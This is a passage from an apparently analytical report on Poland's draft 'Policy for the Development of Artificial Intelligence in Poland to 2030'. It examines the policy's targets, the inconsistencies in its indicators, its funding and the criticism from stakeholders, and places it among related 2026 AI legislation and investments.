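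The committee's members received the AI Policy Task Force's report on 5 September and had until 11 September to comment. On 17 September Standerski (2025), writing as the committee's deputy chair, announced that the committee had accepted the report. Standerski was also a state secretary in the ministry that had submitted it. The data protection authority, which took part as an adviser, had submitted its position, and the committee passed this on to the digital affairs minister to use if he wished.

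The committee had accepted an account of the task force's own work. The yearly report to the full cabinet was meant to cover the work of the whole government. The report for 2024 was due on 1 September 2025, four days before the committee's members received the task force's document. By then, the ministry had been working for months on a policy to replace the 2020 one.

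## The drafts of a new policy to 2030

The "Policy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Poland to 2030" (the 2030 policy) would repeal and replace the 2020 policy. The Ministry of Digital Affairs published a first version for comment in June 2025, revised it in November and issued a draft cabinet resolution on 15 April 2026. The Council of Ministers had apparently not adopted it by early December 2026, which would leave the 2020 policy in force.

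### From an update to a new policy

In January 2024 the government was still planning to update the 2020 policy, but the ministry later wrote a new text instead. In the introduction, it cited an expert study on the update for the general remark that AI creates both opportunities and challenges for national economies. It also named as sources the AI Working Group's recommendations and a Polish Economic Institute report on where Poland might find a niche in AI. It did not list PL/AI, the advisory team Gawkowski had appointed, so the team's role is unclear.

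The working group's members commented from 8 to 23 May 2025, and the public consultation ran from 5 June to 1 July. According to Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's impact assessment, *Ocena skutków regulacji* (2026), nearly 200 people and organisations proposed about 1,000 changes, and the ministry published a compilation of them.

The formal consultation began with the draft resolution. The ministry planned to send it to almost 70 organisations, as well as regulators, trade unions, employers' federations and the 16 provincial governors, and gave them 30 days to comment. On the date of the draft, the ministry also wrote to the Social Dialogue Council, where the government meets unions and employers (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, 2026).

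### The ministry's reasons

In its justification, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji argued that AI and the law around it had changed greatly since 2020. The EU had adopted the AI Act. The European Commission had published its AI Continent Action Plan, on computing centres, data and skills, in April 2025, and its Apply AI Strategy, on using AI in industry and public services, that October. The ministry wanted Polish measures to fit these plans.

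The ministry also described domestic problems, including too little computing power, limited access to data and a shortage of specialists. In 2024, 5.9% of Polish firms with at least ten employees used AI, compared with 13.5% across the EU, and only Romania had a lower share. Because the ministry expected the Polish labour market to lose 2.1 million workers by 2035, it treated automation more as a necessity than as a threat.

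Neither the justification nor the impact assessment mentions the ministry's own 2024 review or the four faults it found in how the government carried out the 2020 policy. A reader of only these two documents would conclude that the old policy had simply become outdated.

### Goals and targets

The policy text, the Council of Ministers' *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 r.*, is an annex to the resolution. Its vision is for Poland to be among the leaders of the "AI Continent", the European Commission's name for a Europe that leads the world in AI. Four main chapters cover the Polish AI ecosystem, public administration, business, and trustworthy AI, and a final chapter covers coordination and funding. The five goals have 19 targets for 2030.

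| Goal | Main targets for 2030 |
|---|---|
| A coordinated AI ecosystem | AI computing power in PLGrid, the national supercomputing network, up from 3 to 40 exaflops |
| A society with more than basic practical AI skills | At least 30% of the population with such skills; 80% more graduates in AI-related subjects; 50% more AI doctorates |
| An efficient state that uses AI | AI tools in 80% of bodies that perform public tasks; trials of the Polish language model PLLuM in 1,000 public bodies; court proceedings at least 30% shorter |
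| Poland as the "heart" of the AI Continent | AI in 34% of small and medium-sized firms; 50% more venture capital and private equity for AI; at least 1% of GDP from companies that build AI |
| Human-centred, trustworthy AI | Public trust in AI up by at least 20%; a public tool against disinformation; attention to excluded people's needs in every public-sector AI system |

The government would develop two "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with support services, in Poznań and Kraków. Researchers and companies would get access through vouchers. A platform called AI HUB Poland would help public offices choose, test and share AI systems. Offices designing a new digital service would have to consider whether AI could be useful in it. Ministries would write plans for introducing AI in seven key sectors, including energy, cybersecurity and financial services.

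The computing target of 40 exaflops, about 13 times the baseline, is difficult to interpret. A chart in the same draft shows little more than 50 petaflops allocated through PLGrid in September 2025, about a sixtieth of the 3 exaflops given as the baseline. The gap probably arises because AI calculations use less precise numbers, so the same machine can perform many more of them per second. The ministry did not specify the precision, so it is unclear how much new hardware the target requires.

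The target for the courts looks the least realistic. The ministry noted that Polish courts use more than 2,200 poorly integrated IT systems and still keep case files on paper, which makes it impossible to train models on real files. The courts would first have to finish an earlier stage of digitisation, for which the draft has no date.

The ministry also hoped that by 2030 Poland would be in the top 10–20 of three international rankings. At the time of the draft, Poland ranked 34th of 188 countries in the AI Readiness Index, 36th of 83 in the Tortoise Global AI Index and 24th of 36 in Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool.

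### The indicators

The Rada Ministrów draft has 49 indicators, each with a target, a year and a responsible body or data source. Thirty-three are product indicators, which count outputs such as programmes, reports and trials. The other 16 are result indicators, which are meant to measure the effects of those outputs.

| Indicator | Baseline | Target | Due | Body named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 5.9% (2024) | 34% | 2030 | Statistics Poland |
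| AI doctorates a year | 50 | 100 | 2030 | Science ministry's data |
| Open data resources on the state portal | 41,500 | 100,000 | 2030 | The portal, dane.gov.pl |
| Safety and ethics audits of organisations using AI | 0 | 500 | 2030 | NASK |
| AI trials in administration | 0 | 30 | 2028 | Ministry of Digital Affairs and others |
| Regulatory sandboxes for AI | 0 | 3 | 2028 | Ministry of Digital Affairs |
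| Sector plans adopted | 0 | 8 | 2026 | Six ministries |
| Adult patients covered by an AI health-analysis tool | 0% | 70% | 2026 | e-Health Centre |

An auditor could check most of these figures, but several contradict other parts of the draft. The draft gives an 80% rise in graduates, but its indicator table shows a rise of about 24%, from 16,161 to 20,000 a year. For doctorates, it gives a 50% rise, while the table shows a doubling. The draft also calls for eight sector plans but names only seven sectors.

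The most important business target, the share of firms using AI in 2030, has a similar problem. Early in the draft the target is 10%, compared with a ministry forecast of 6.8%, but in the table it is 34%, with no explanation. The forecast was probably too low, since the ministry's data imply that Poland's share rose by at least two percentage points between 2023 and 2024. Even so, reaching 34% would require growth of nearly five points a year from 2024.

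Another indicator requires AI to increase GDP per hour worked by an average of 12.5% a year, which would raise productivity by about 80% over five years. The ministry did not say whether the figure includes inflation, or how it would separate AI's contribution from other factors.

Six of the 16 result indicators measure the share of trained people who learned something. The target for officials is 50%, so the ministry could meet it by training only ten officials, if five of them acquired new knowledge. The target for court staff is 30%, so it could be met even if most trainees learned nothing. A better indicator would be the share of all officials or court staff who can use AI safely.

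The timetable is another difficulty, because seven indicators are due in 2026 and by December the cabinet had apparently not adopted the policy. The health tool has separate EU funding and may reach its target anyway. The sector plans depend more directly on the policy and need six ministries to agree.

### Who is responsible

The draft resolution has three short paragraphs, in which the Council of Ministers would establish the new policy, repeal the 2020 resolution and set the date the new one takes effect. The minister in charge of computerisation would coordinate the policy under the supervision of the Digital Affairs Committee, and other ministries and agencies would be responsible for the indicators assigned to them. The minister's duties are all in the annex.

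The tables have a column headed "responsible body/data source", so a body listed there may only supply data. Statistics Poland, for example, is the only body named for the share of firms using AI, but it counts firms and does not help them adopt AI. The lists of actions in each chapter name almost no responsible bodies. The ministry would fill this gap by agreeing a schedule with the other bodies within three months of the policy's adoption, much as the yearly implementation plans were supposed to do under the 2020 policy.

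Under the draft, the minister would send the Digital Affairs Committee a report by the end of March each year and publish it online. The report would describe progress and problems and make recommendations to individual members of the committee. A short update on the indicators would follow by the end of October. The minister would also review the policy every year with the rest of the cabinet, and a monitoring committee that includes non-governmental organisations would advise the ministry. Outsiders could notice if a report was late because it would be published, but the draft sets no consequences for a ministry that misses its targets.

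### The money

In the impact assessment, the Ministry of Digital Affairs put the policy's effect on public spending at zero for every year of the following decade. It explained that the resolution creates no spending programmes and that funding for individual actions would be decided separately. The responsible bodies are to use their own resources.

The funding chapter mostly lists existing funds. The largest item is the SMART Path, a PLN 13.8 billion EU-funded competition for innovative projects. Another PLN 3.8 billion is for strategic technologies, and neither sum is only for AI. The chapter also lists an investment of almost €1 billion in digital healthcare, but the ministry acknowledged that this money had already been distributed and could not finance new projects.

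The government planned to spend PLN 162 million from the state budget on the AI factories in 2026, up from PLN 60 million in 2025. It also planned PLN 20–30 million a year for language models and roughly PLN 100 million for the ministry's other AI work, bringing the total for 2026 to nearly PLN 300 million. An AI Funds Council, created by three ministers and four public funding institutions, would advise on this spending. A separate fund for advanced technology has PLN 300 million of public money, which private investors are expected to at least double.

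### What changed between the drafts

The later versions follow the Commission's plans more closely. The April version includes passages based on the Apply AI Strategy, such as the principle that offices should consider AI for every new digital service. These must be additions, because the June 2025 draft came before the strategy. The copyright section also grew after June 2025, since it covers the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published that July.

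Much of the introduction stayed the same. The ministry had already argued in the earlier text on gov.pl that the technological race was far from decided and that Poland should use advantages such as its digitised society. The November 2025 revision (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, 2025) has the same opening chapters as the April text and ends with the same passage on venture capital.

The ministry probably made few changes over the winter. In April 2026 the draft still gave the end of 2025 as the planned completion date for adding a PLLuM assistant to mObywatel, the government's mobile app. It also still used the future tense for PLLuM reaching selected public institutions "in 2025".

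### Objections and answers

The Polish Chamber of Information Technology and Telecommunications (PIIT) wanted a policy that would work as an operational plan. In its *Uwagi do Polityki rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji do 2030 roku* (2025), dated 30 June, PIIT called the draft a step towards consistency with the Commission's plan but found the means of execution insufficient. It also wanted measurable targets for the plan's main components.

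The April draft largely meets the demand for numbers, although they contain errors. It does less about execution, because it gives the coordinating minister neither new money nor authority over other ministers. In a reply to an MP about funding, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji said it planned to strengthen coordination, link the existing financial instruments and prepare new ones specifically for AI. These steps would address part of PIIT's criticism, but they depend on the same separate decisions as the rest of the policy.

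Watchdog Polska, a civic network that campaigns for open government, objected to the lack of a register of AI uses in the public sector and complained that the ministry had ignored earlier advice. In the April text, the ministry planned something close to such a register, a single public list of the AI systems used in administration, with their functions and basic technical parameters. But the list has no indicator, deadline or responsible body, and it is missing from the chapter's summary of main actions, so it would be easy to drop. The ministry credited the AI Working Group's recommendations in its choice of key sectors, but it did not explain in the draft which other proposals it had accepted or rejected.

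On 7 June, Bankier.pl's *Przedsiębiorcy chcą „ulgi na adopcję AI* (2026) reported the response to the April version from AI Chamber, an organisation of technology companies. Its members wanted tax relief for firms that adopt AI and a concise operational plan that business owners could understand. The draft offers firms advice, competitions for AI vouchers and free access to regulatory sandboxes for small and medium-sized companies, but no such tax relief. The schedule due three months after adoption could become the operational plan, though the ministry would write it for public bodies. Any concession to AI Chamber would have to appear in the version that goes to the cabinet.

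PIIT and AI Chamber made similar complaints almost a year apart. Both wanted to know what the government would do, and in April the ministry was still postponing most of those details until after adoption.

### What went ahead separately in 2026

On 9 June 2026, before the 2030 AI policy was adopted, the cabinet (Rada Ministrów) adopted the state digitalisation strategy, *Strategia Cyfryzacji Państwa* (2026). The AI policy is meant to be consistent with this strategy. According to Interia Biznes' *Przyjęto nową strategię cyfryzacji państwa. "Mówimy o dekadzie zmian"* (2026), the strategy runs to 2035 and provides for the full digitisation of key public services by 2030. The ministry may have wanted the broader strategy in place first, but that would not explain the delay after June.

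In July the cabinet passed a resolution allowing Poland to join the EU's programme for AI gigafactories, computing centres much larger than the AI factories. The government committed €100 million and guaranteed that it would buy part of a future centre's computing capacity, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa buduje potęgę AI. Polska chce inwestycji wartej ponad 10 mld zł* (2026). Private consortia would design, finance, build and run the centre, at a cost of more than PLN 10 billion. Joining the programme was one of the actions in the April draft, so the cabinet has committed money to part of the policy without adopting the whole.

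Supervising AI required a statute. On 11 June the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, passed an act on AI systems to apply the AI Act in Poland. Rzeczpospolita's *Obywatele będą mogli skarżyć łamanie przepisów o AI. Sejm przyjął ustawę* (2026) explained that the act provides for a supervisory commission, regulatory sandboxes and a right for citizens to complain about violations. The president had signed it by late July, according to Interia Biznes' *Koniec z inwigilacją przez AI. Powstanie pierwsza w UE piaskownica regulacyjna* (2026).

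On 18 September the Sejm appointed Pamela Krzypkowska to chair the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji). In October 2025 she headed the ministry's research and innovation department, which reviewed the 2020 policy and is in charge of the new draft. She said in Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026) that the commission's first priority should be labelling deepfakes. The commission has since held its first meeting, opened online services for complaints and individual opinions, and begun recruiting an advisory council.
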